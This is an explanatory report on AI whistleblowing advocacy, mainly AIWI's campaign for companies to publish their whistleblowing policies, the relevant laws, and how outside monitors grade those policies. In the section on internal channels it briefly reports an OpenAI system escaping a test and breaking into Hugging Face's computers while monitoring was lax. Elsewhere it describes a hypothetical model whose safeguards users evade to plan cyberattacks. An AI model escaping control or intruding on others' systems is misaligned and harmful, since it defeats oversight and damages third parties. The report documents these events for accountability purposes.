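# Advocacy groups pressing AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies

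## Where can an AI company's employee take a safety concern, and who helps?

Whistleblowing is when someone inside an organisation reports danger or wrongdoing to a person or body able to act on it. Staff at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, often learn of a risk well before any regulator or journalist could. Since 2024 a handful of small organisations have tried to make reporting safer for them. Some grade the companies or file complaints against them, and others find lawyers for individual employees. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, formerly OAISIS) helps individuals and runs a campaign, Publish Your Policies, that asks the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

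A company's whistleblowing policy sets out who may report which concerns and to whom, how the company will investigate, and how it will protect the person who reports. It usually names internal channels, such as a hotline, a compliance team or a board committee, and states whether staff can use them anonymously. It forbids retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, loss of equity and any other punishment for reporting. A fuller policy also sets deadlines for replying to the reporter, limits who may learn the reporter's name, allows appeals, provides a separate route for complaints about senior managers, and lists external channels, such as regulators.

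Such promises may bind the company less than they appear to. AIWI warned in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it does so expressly and the employment contract does not remove that right. American technology companies normally employ people "at will", which leaves managers free to dismiss them.

### An employee with a worrying test result

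*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case that shows the difficulty. A company trains a model that beats its competitors. A routine safety test then reveals that a user who gets around the model's safeguards can make it plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company, in a hurry, adds protections that its own staff think are easy to evade, publicly misstates the test results and releases the model.

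An employee with a safety concern about a release can report it internally, go to a regulator or attorney general, go to the press, or stay silent. Reporting internally is the quickest way to stop the release if someone in charge is willing to stop it. A regulator or attorney general has no stake in the release, but may also have no power over it and little technical knowledge. The press can make the concern public within days, but US law gives almost no protection to employees who go to the press.

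Pay and immigration status give many employees reasons to stay silent. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. It also notes that the right of many foreign staff to stay in the United States depends on their jobs.

### How the subject became public in 2024

OpenAI had given departing staff another reason to keep quiet, which hardly anyone outside the company knew about. Its exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, in a passage quoted by Willison, that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting it existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

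Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, refused to sign. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* gives the sequence of events. He announced his departure in April 2024. On 11 May he confirmed on the web forum LessWrong that he had not signed, and that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. Journalists valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. Piper's article appeared on 17 May, and the next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the term from its standard exit papers and promised to release former staff from it, except where the agreement bound both sides.

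Altman apologised and wrote that he had not known about the equity threat. Gizmodo, citing documents leaked to Vox, reported that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. AIWI cites one estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements that summer.

On 4 June thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

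1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not use vested benefits to punish such criticism.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise risks with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise risks with the public too, so long as they protect trade secrets.
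4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for the companies because it would excuse a breach of confidentiality. But the signatories said that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try that first.

William Saunders, one of the signatories, gave examples of adequate and inadequate reporting processes in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. In his good version, a report goes simultaneously to every board member, a regulator with authority over the subject, and a technically trained official at another public body. In his bad version, a phone line leads to a single board member who can identify the caller and bury an embarrassing concern. A company with either process could truthfully advertise a whistleblower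 line, so an employee learns little from the fact that one exists.

Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reported that some OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that the agreements made staff waive federal rights. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators, according to the Associated Press account in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stifling disclosures that the law protects (Grassley, 2024). AIWI knows of no public sign that the SEC acted on the complaint.

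OpenAI's promise to back away from such terms applied only to OpenAI. Bullock and Arnold observed that the law had not changed, so any other AI company could still propose them.

### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower statutes protect people who report a breach of law, but many of the risks that worry AI staff don't involve one. In the case of the dangerous model, Bullock and Arnold thought a creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but they called it highly uncertain whether any law had been broken. An employee fired for quietly telling a government agency about the test might have no legal claim. The law has long protected federal civil servants who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, but it has not protected most employees of private companies. Exceptions include railway workers and, under state law, employees in New York.

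Legal protection also depends on where the employee reports. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, forbids retaliation against people who report securities violations. In *Digital Realty* (2018), the Supreme Court limited that protection to people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only the company's compliance team and is then fired has no claim under Dodd-Frank. The Act applies to AI safety only indirectly, for instance when a company has misled investors about its safety practices.

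California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the Act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk".

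That last term covers only a single incident that threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user.

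Large developers must also run an internal process that covered employees can use anonymously. They must send the employee who made the report a monthly update on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any who are accused in the report. All frontier developers, large or small, must notify covered employees of their rights through a permanent workplace notice or a yearly written notice.

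The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 does not require a company to publish its whistleblowing policy, so a company can comply with the chapter without telling outsiders, including people weighing a job offer, how its internal reporting channel works. From 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of covered employees' reports, but it will include only reports the attorney general has reviewed, not those that stayed inside a company.

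The imagined employee's protection would be uncertain even in California. Damage in the tens of millions of dollars falls far below SB 53's billion-dollar threshold. The attack would also start with a human user, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* interprets the Act as excluding attacks that a human directs, whatever their scale. The company's false account of its test results may give the employee stronger grounds for a report. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks or how they handle them, and any employee, covered or not, may report a suspected violation of law to the government. But the false statement would also have to concern a risk large enough to count as catastrophic.

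LawAI found other weaknesses. It is not yet clear who counts as a "covered employee"; the term might include everyone who works on information security, or only part of a safety team. It excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to probe models for dangerous behaviour. The law does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. The labour commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, while the maximum fine for other violations of the Act is $1 million. A lawsuit is the greater threat to the employer, because once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

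The duty to run an anonymous channel also applies to few companies. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI identified OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both conditions.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a summary of the rules other places have added. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53 that take effect in January 2027, and METR thinks the wording of the Illinois law may protect disclosure to the press. In the European Union, the Whistleblowing Directive gives enforceable protection to people whose contracts fall under EU law. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. The EU's AI Office takes reports through an online tool, and companies that signed its code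 of practice for general-purpose AI have agreed to inform workers, but again not the public, of their whistleblower protection policy every year.

No federal equivalent exists yet. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger even where no law forbids it, and it would void contracts that waive this right. It would not cover disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called the amendment the bill's best chance of reaching a vote. By September, there was almost no prospect that Congress would act on AI before the November elections,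 according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

### Is it safer to avoid the internal channel?

The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, especially those run by a company's legal department. Company lawyers owe their duty to the company. They don't have to pass a complaint to the government, and in a later dispute they may act against the person who made it.

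AIWI repeats this advice and supports it with two figures in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025): 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021 came from people who had first reported internally, and such people made up 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented. The first figure describes people who received SEC awards, a small and unusual group.

Accounts of the second figure differ. A month later AIWI put it at "over 90%", credited it to research by "Kohn et al." and applied it to federal whistleblower laws in general, not just the SEC's. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents SEC whistleblowers, leads the National Whistleblower Center, so the statistic and the advice may well have the same origin. The number could still be right, but it should not count as independent support.

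Even if accurate, the 95% figure would be a poor guide to risk, because it is the share of punished people who had reported internally. An employee deciding what to do needs to know the share of internal reporters whom their employers punish, and calculating that requires knowing how many people report internally. Suppose 1,000 people report concerns, 950 internally and 50 straight to a regulator, and employers punish one in ten of each group. Internal reporters would then make up 95 of the 100 retaliation cases, even though both routes are equally risky.

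The share of all reporters who began internally is probably higher than 75%, because that figure comes from a sample of people who all eventually went to the SEC. It leaves out people who told a manager and went no further, and they may well be the majority. If the share were 75%, and those who began internally suffered 95% of the retaliation, their risk would be about six times that of the others. With a higher share, the gap in risk would be smaller.

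Internal reporting may still be riskier, because an employer cannot punish someone for an outside report it does not know about. Dodd-Frank does not protect employees who report only internally, but California law protects reports to a manager as well as reports to the state. The blanket warning against internal reporting is therefore too strong for a covered employee in San Francisco.

Another worry, raised by recent events at OpenAI, is that the company will hear the concern and carry on. In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Altman in October. According to the lawmakers, who cited The New York Times, two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI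 was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, the internal route failed for a reason other than retaliation.

The same letter concerned three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied that safety concerns had played a part. The three replied that they had never given confidential information to outsiders. In an opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and his co-authors Alex Turner and Amber Scorah relayed Balesni's claim that OpenAI had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch runs AIWI and is a party to the argument. The dispute is about contact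 with outsiders, so it is poor evidence on whether hotlines are safe. It does suggest that even people whose work includes talking to outsiders can be unsure which contact is authorised.

### Who helps

AIWI advises employees to talk to an independent lawyer before raising any serious concern, inside or outside the company, which is a narrower recommendation than the National Whistleblower Center's. Several organisations exist to help employees get that advice.

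AIWI itself dates from 2024. Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, both former technology entrepreneurs, lead it, and in January 2026 its host was Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a long-established German support organisation. Its published descriptions of itself name no funders. It offers individuals three main services:

- The Contact Hub puts them in touch with specialised non-profits and with lawyers, many of whom work for free.
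- Third Opinion serves people who are not sure whether what they have seen is dangerous. They put a question anonymously, over a secure platform, to independent experts whom they and AIWI choose together.
- Defense Grants give whistleblowers financial support.

Third Opinion is limited because employees must frame their questions without revealing confidential information. In the case of the dangerous model, the whole concern is a confidential test result, so an expert could explain what such a result would mean but could not check the result itself.

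Psst, a non-profit for whistleblowers in the technology industry, helps workers avoid coming forward alone. It stores the information they submit and looks for matches between people who have noticed the same problem. Jennifer Gibson, a California-qualified lawyer, co-founded and directs Psst. She also helped review AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's policy, so the two groups are not fully independent of each other. Matching works best for problems that many people can see. Perhaps only five people know about a given safety test, so a worker who reports a problem with it may never be matched with anyone.

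Whistleblower Aid, an American non-profit, provides lawyers who represent whistleblowers and help them disclose information lawfully. Its best-known technology clients are Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security. Both cases largely concerned what a company had told investors and regulators, which existing law covers. Lawyers can do much less for a client whose company has released a dangerous model without breaking any law.

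LASST, the organisation behind the AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund, helps pay lawyers' fees and other legal expenses. METR lists the fund among its resources for finding a lawyer.

SB 53 does not name any of these groups as a recipient for disclosures. An employee who gives confidential material to a support organisation, rather than to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with the right role inside the company, cannot count on the Act's protection. Consulting a lawyer privately is the safer first step. The lawyer will want to know what the company's whistleblowing policy promises, and at most AI companies only staff can look that up.

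## What does the AI Whistleblower Initiative ask companies to publish, and why?

AIWI wants every leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy in full, and then to publish evidence of how well the policy works. Its founder, Koch, explained why in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that companies racing to build powerful AI can cooperate on safety only if each believes what the others say about their speed and precautions, and that such statements are easier to believe when insiders can safely contradict false ones.

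AIWI says it was founded in early 2024, and Koch traces the idea to mid-2023. The group launched its first public service, Third Opinion, on 12 December 2024 under its original name, OAISIS (OAISIS, *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments*, 2024). It changed its name to AIWI in July 2025.

Whistleblower-Netzwerk hosts the project, and its managing director, Kosmas Zittel, is on AIWI's team. Nathan Labenz, who presents the podcast, told listeners that he had made modest donations to AIWI and helped it raise money. He has a personal interest in the subject, because OpenAI dropped him from a group testing GPT-4 after he took his concerns to a board member. Koch said in the same interview that AIWI was still seeking money for a legal study.

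### The campaign and its supporters

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign on 30 July 2025 at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. Its press release, *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), claimed over 30 supporters, and its newsletter that day listed 33. A LessWrong post, *Call on AI Companies*, lists 35 (24 organisations and 11 individuals), adding Kokotajlo and the AI policy group Fathom.

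Some signatories, such as Transparency International and the Government Accountability Project, specialise in whistleblowing, while others, such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute, work on AI policy. The individual signatories are mostly academics, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. The National Whistleblower Center also signed, although it advises insiders to avoid internal channels. The two positions are compatible, because a lawyer can also use a published policy to show a client its flaws.

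The coalition has fewer independent members than its size suggests. It includes AIWI's host and Psst, whose director has helped with AIWI's work. AIWI also cites as support for the campaign the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which called for publication that same month. But the group had contributed to the index's research on whistleblowing, according to a newsletter from OAISIS (2025).

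### Level 0, Level 1 and Level 2

AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, rates how much each company discloses. A company reaches Level 0 by stating that it has a whistleblowing policy, promising in general terms not to retaliate, and giving a hotline number or email address. AIWI considers this insufficient because none of it helps outsiders judge the policy.

For Level 1, a company must publish the policy itself, including every version if it varies between countries. AIWI gives examples of what the published material should cover:

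- whom the policy protects and which wrongdoing it covers, with most of the documents it relies on also public (for instance Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, on managing severe risks from its models)
- where to report, who investigates, how long the investigation and feedback take, and how to appeal
- what keeps the investigators independent
- what protection and support reporters receive, and when they may go to the authorities or the public
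- a clear statement that the policy creates rights an individual can enforce, and who holds them
- a commitment from senior leaders that the policy is active and essential to the company's culture

AIWI calls Level 1 insufficient because hostile leaders or a hostile culture can defeat even a strong policy.

Level 2 therefore requires evidence of how the system works in practice. A company would publish the number of reports it received and resolved, which problems it fixed, how many people complained of retaliation, and what share of reporters later left. It would also publish appeal rates, reporters' satisfaction, the share of anonymous reports, and survey results on whether staff know and trust the system. AIWI also wants regular reviews, ideally by an outside auditor, and offers to help companies find one at no charge. It treats Level 1 as the minimum and Level 2 as the goal.

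The Level 2 figures would be hard to interpret. AIWI warns that a low number of reports is not necessarily good. Koch would like to see the share of reports made anonymously fall over time, because that could show growing trust, but it would also fall if the most frightened employees stopped reporting. At a company with only a few reports a year, a summary of outcomes could also reveal who had reported.

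At launch, AIWI rated six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. It credited all six with reaching Level 0, but only OpenAI with reaching Level 1, and none with reaching Level 2.

AIWI states prominently that these ratings measure disclosure, not quality. The difference is clearest at xAI, which answered a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025). xAI said that its human resources department oversees whistleblowing and that management must approve an investigation before it starts. The policy does not allow anonymous reports, protects only current employees and sets no deadlines.

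If xAI put that policy on its website, it could join OpenAI at Level 1 without improving any protections. The missing deadlines might not count against it, because OpenAI told the institute that its own policy had none either. A company with an excellent but unpublished policy would stay at Level 0. Publication would still have some value at xAI, because job applicants could learn that they would have no anonymous channel and outsiders could check the company's answers against the document.

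### What the evidence supports

AIWI mainly argues that the public needs to know whether companies' internal reporting channels work, because many risks will be visible only to insiders and most insiders report internally first. To persuade companies, it adds that good whistleblowing systems benefit the companies that run them. Most of its statistics support this second claim, which is a reason to have a good system but not necessarily to publish the policy.

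One such statistic comes from a survey of over 1,200 companies, in which AIWI reports that a third of those that had lost money through misconduct uncovered more than 80% of the damage through their whistleblowing channels. *Whistleblowing Report 2021* (Hauser, Bretti-Rainalter and Blumer, 2021) surveyed 1,239 companies in Germany, France, Britain and Switzerland, but this result covers only those that had both a whistleblowing system and a loss in 2020. Working back from the published percentages gives about 235 such companies, of which 77 uncovered more than 80% of their losses this way.

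Those 77 may also overstate their success, since a company can count only the losses it knows about. In each country, more than half of the companies with a system said it had never uncovered a financial loss. EQS Group, which sells whistleblowing software, funded the survey and employed one of its authors. Whistleblower-Netzwerk was a partner in the project and wrote the preface.

AIWI also cites a George Washington University study, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. AIWI quotes the study's finding that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. The reports dated from 2004 to 2017 and came through a system sold by NAVEX Global, according to slides by Welch (2021).

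NAVEX Global (2018) described the link between internal reporting and business performance as a correlation. Well-run companies might both encourage reports and stay out of court, so the reporting system may deserve less of the credit. The study still helps with Level 2 because it gives readers a reason not to treat a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company.

A study of about 70 companies in the Netherlands is more relevant to publication. Koch says that Transparency International's Dutch branch conducted it and found large improvements in internal systems between 2019 and 2024. He credits the EU Whistleblowing Directive for these improvements, so they are stronger evidence for legislation than for voluntary disclosure.

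AIWI cites Google's place in the bottom three to argue that the quality of internal systems varies widely. But Koch said Google ranked last partly because it was not transparent. If the study marked companies down for secrecy, Google's rank doesn't show that its unpublished policy is bad. The study also found that 54% of the companies publish statistics on whistleblowing cases, usually in their annual reports, so part of what AIWI asks for at Level 2 is already common among the Dutch companies. Several large companies also publish their policies, including the chip-equipment maker ASML, Heineken and the bank ABN Amro.

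AIWI's own research is the only evidence here that comes from AI companies. Koch said he and his colleagues had spoken to about 170 governance researchers and some insiders. They also surveyed insiders anonymously, at first through a separate link for each company, which they passed around their network, and then through an open call. In the results he gave in August 2025:

- 55% of respondents worked at companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know it existed or where to find it
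- more than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers
- about half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk
- all of them doubted that the government would understand or act on a report
- all of them supported publication of the policies

Koch gave no number of respondents, so "all" could mean a handful of people. Those who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may also be unusually worried or sympathetic to its aims. The results are enough to show that some insiders don't know their company's policy, but not to estimate how many. AIWI has since started another survey, developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It includes questions meant to identify respondents who don't work at the companies, and AIWI plans to publish a report.

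A company could email its policy to staff who don't know about it, but publishing the policy does more to help employees who are afraid to show interest in it. One respondent told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable to ask about the procedures directly, and a former insider said that managers were automatically told when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. An employee can read a public document at home without the company knowing. A lawyer can read it before the client has reported anything, and a job applicant can compare it with a competitor's.

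Outside experts could also find faults that staff would miss. AIWI wrote on LessWrong that it had good reason to believe several companies' policies violated the EU Whistleblowing Directive. It offered to give details privately, so the public cannot judge the accusation, but publishing the policies would do much to settle it. AIWI's campaign page cites no study of whether companies treat whistleblowers better after publishing their policies, though this is plausible because outside criticism can put pressure on companies.

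### Objections and replies

AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their whistleblowing policies, because these contain procedures and legal guarantees, not trade secrets. The argument is convincing about the documents themselves. But according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, executives worry that strong protection for whistleblowers could make their companies unmanageable, or let staff release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. This is an objection to what a policy might promise, and a company could address it by publishing a policy with clear limits on disclosure.

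Koch replies to the executives that a good internal channel brings problems to them early, before an employee goes to a regulator or the press. The journalist who wrote the article has worked with many whistleblowers and agreed that almost all of them had tried an official channel before going to the media.

xAI gave the Future of Life Institute a simpler reason for keeping its policy private, which was that it "only applies to xAI employees". This overlooks applicants, who may become employees, and members of the public who depend on those employees to report a danger.

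Koch described publication as a litmus test. He argued that it costs essentially nothing, so a company that refuses either has not thought about whistleblowing or does not care. That goes too far, because publication may carry risks. A company's lawyers may reasonably fear that critics will use a published promise against it, or that a court will treat the promise as binding. A company that refuses for these reasons does not necessarily treat whistleblowers badly.

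A published policy can also serve as public relations. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and Transformer questioned how much of it was serious. AIWI says that Volkswagen and Apple also published theirs only after scandals or public pressure. AIWI accepts that publishing a policy does not guarantee protection, so it also asks for Level 2. But companies would compile most of the Level 2 figures themselves, so without an independent audit they could serve the same purpose.

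Publishing a policy also does not make it binding. AIWI noted on LessWrong that, without an express right to sue, an employee who reports a breach of the company's RSP may still have no legal protection. Level 1 is meant to include a clear statement about enforceable rights, but AIWI presents its list as examples, and a company might publish its whole policy without creating any such rights. Publication would at least let an employee's lawyer find this out before the employee relies on the policy.

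AIWI planned to increase the pressure on companies in stages. It would first show them the business case for publishing and offer help, then encourage their staff to demand publication, and then turn to public pressure. It hinted at further measures it would not yet disclose.

Koch told Transformer in late 2025 that an AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, although AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch. AIWI had contacted the company and asked its employees whether they supported the campaign's aims. Koch said he was comfortable with AIWI's legal position and declined to name the company because he still hoped to work with it. His account is the only public one, so it is unclear whether the company objected to the demand that it publish its policy or to AIWI contacting its employees.

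## How do AI Lab Watch, the Midas Project and other monitors judge the companies?

Besides AIWI, three outside monitors have judged how AI companies treat staff who raise concerns. AI Lab Watch is a one-person website, the Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on AI risk, and the Midas Project is a watchdog group. The institute examines whistleblowing policies most closely, while the other two mostly track whether companies act safely and keep their promises.

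### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 and described it as unfunded, unincorporated and entirely his own work. He listed actions that companies could take to reduce extreme risks, then scored each company on them. The first version included whistleblowing in its internal governance category. According to a critic who posted as Dan H, whistleblower policies were worth 30% of the points in that category and avoiding non-disparagement agreements another 20%.

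Dan H of the Center for AI Safety, which had co-sponsored a California AI bill, found these weights odd. He recalled that California already had many whistleblower protections, and objected that the category gave no points for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. He also thought it undervalued companies such as Microsoft and Google, where established procedures make it harder for one leader to act alone. He considered the scorecard too quirky to put social pressure on anyone.

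Stein-Perlman thanked him, said he disagreed with some of the facts and offered to write a detailed reply if readers wanted one. On whistleblowing, the objection about California law is weak, because most whistleblower law at the time covered only reports of lawbreaking and a good company policy could still add a lot. The point about audit committees is stronger, because an employee with a complaint about senior managers needs someone independent to take it to.

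Another reader suggested scoring whether a company encourages or discourages whistleblowing. Stein-Perlman asked what a company could publish to prove this, since he wanted criteria that people could check objectively. Outsiders can check whether a policy is public but can rarely tell whether staff trust it.

He later added a page of "integrity incidents", announced in AI Lab Watch's *New page*. The page collects cases in which companies misled people, broke promises or otherwise behaved badly, and it has a section on Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements. He had planned to compare the companies overall but gave up because he had little confidence in any judgement he could justify to readers.

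He also warned readers not to infer too much from the length of a company's section, because he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and heard more about some companies than others. OpenAI and Anthropic also said more in public and made more commitments that they could break. He knew of no incidents at xAI, apart from matters personal to Elon Musk. He attributed this to xAI never talking about safety, and did not take it as a sign that xAI could be trusted.

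In 2025 Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. The new version has seven categories, and none of them is whistleblowing:

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% |
| Preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers | 21% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% |
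| Planning | 6% |

In July 2025, overall scores on AI Lab Watch ranged from 27% for Anthropic to 1% for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Google DeepMind scored 21%, OpenAI 17% and xAI 3%. About two of xAI's three points came from the category for sharing information about risks. That category is the closest to AIWI's concerns, but it is based on what a company discloses about incidents, risks and capabilities, and does not cover how the company treats the employee who first noticed the problem.

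Commenters on Stein-Perlman's *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* disputed whether the percentages meant anything. One asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean and called it silly to score companies by guesswork. Stein-Perlman admitted that he did not "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were much better than nothing. One of the site's designers defended them as a way to help readers find the interesting parts. The scores are probably best used that way, as an index to the underlying evidence.

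That evidence is now out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives 15 September 2025 as the site's last update. The institute still uses Stein-Perlman's list of safety research but has to add newer work itself.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades whistleblowing policies

The institute publishes its index about twice a year and uses three indicators for whistleblowing. The first measures how much of the policy is public, on a scale much like AIWI's Levels 1 and 2. The second measures the quality of the policy, and the third covers the company's culture and how it has treated people who have spoken up.

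To grade quality, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in its July edition, split a good policy into 29 items and scored each from 0 to 10. The items come mainly from ISO 37002, an international guideline for whistleblowing systems, from guidelines by the International Chamber of Commerce, and from the EU Whistleblowing Directive. They fall into five groups:

- reporting channels and who may use them
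- protection against retaliation
- how the company investigates
- how it checks that the system works
- provisions specific to AI, such as protection for reporting a breach of the company's safety framework

The overall score is the average of the five group scores. The institute uses public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, and gives a zero where it has no information. It credits AIWI's support for this research but does not name the person who designed the indicator.

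The table shows the scores in the last three editions. An asterisk means the company answered at least part of the institute's questionnaire for that edition.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7* | 5.7* |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9* | 5.6* |
| OpenAI | 3.56* | 4.8* | 5.4* |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | 4.7* |
| xAI | 2.32* | 1.0* | 1.0 |

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute also scored the ISO guideline itself as a "gold standard", giving it 8.35. That score is not fully comparable with the companies' scores, because the guideline has no AI provisions and its average therefore covers four groups instead of five. On the same four groups, OpenAI's score would have fallen to about 3.4 and Anthropic's to about 1.9, while Meta's would have risen to about 3 and Google DeepMind's to 1.8. All four would still have been far below the guideline's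 score.

Google (3.4 points), Meta (2.5) and Anthropic (2.3) had the three largest rises in the table, and each rise came when the company answered the questionnaire for the first time in this period. This was almost inevitable, because the institute scores missing information as zero. Google's score of 1.54 in July 2025 was therefore poor evidence of a bad policy, since the institute could see little more than the company's public code of conduct.

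### What Google's rise shows

For the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Google answered that its whistleblowing policy covers breaches of its AI safety framework, safety concerns where no rule was broken, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements about what its models can do. Its score for AI-specific provisions rose from 0.5 to 9. When the institute asked for a link to a public policy, Google gave its code of conduct and mentioned "several internal policies". Its score for making the policy accessible stayed at 2.

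The institute publishes companies' answers to its questionnaire in full, so Google has now made specific public claims about its policy, and current or former employees who know them to be false can say so. But the institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official statements are true. The answers therefore cannot confirm that the internal documents contain the promised protections, let alone that managers respect them.

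Multiple-choice answers can also overstate a policy. One question was whether the company protects staff who go to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the most generous option, "Full", but added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. The Future of Life Institute still gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for protecting disclosures to the media, then cut the score to 5 in 2026. Readers can at least use OpenAI's note and published policy to question its answer. Google chose the same option and kept its 10 in both editions, but outsiders have no policy to compare its answer with.

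The institute did not accept every answer, though. Google claimed that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may go to regulators if it misses these deadlines. The institute gave it 0 for prompt acknowledgement and 2 for feedback within three months. In 2026 OpenAI claimed only the 7-day and 30-day deadlines and received 10 on both items. The institute does not explain the difference in its published tables. Perhaps the graders gave OpenAI more credit because they could check its answer against a public document. That would be sensible, but then they should have treated Google's other answers with the same caution.

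Google's scores in the 2026 edition give a rough test of how consistent the grading is. Google answered the whistleblowing section with "No changes since last year", so if that answer was accurate, any changes in its scores came from the graders. Its overall score rose from 4.9 to 5.6. The Future of Life Institute raised Google's confidentiality score from 2 to 8 and its score for protecting people who handle reports from 0 to 8. It lowered the score for anonymous two-way reporting, in which investigators can talk to a reporter without learning who it is, from 10 to 0.

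The table also seems to contain an arithmetic error. It gives Google 10 on all four AI-specific items in 2026 but lists their average as 9. With the correct average, Google's overall score would be about 5.8, ahead of Anthropic's. Differences of a few tenths of a point among the top three companies are therefore too small to be meaningful. The gap between those companies and xAI is far too large for such an error to explain, although it too partly reflects what xAI chose to disclose.

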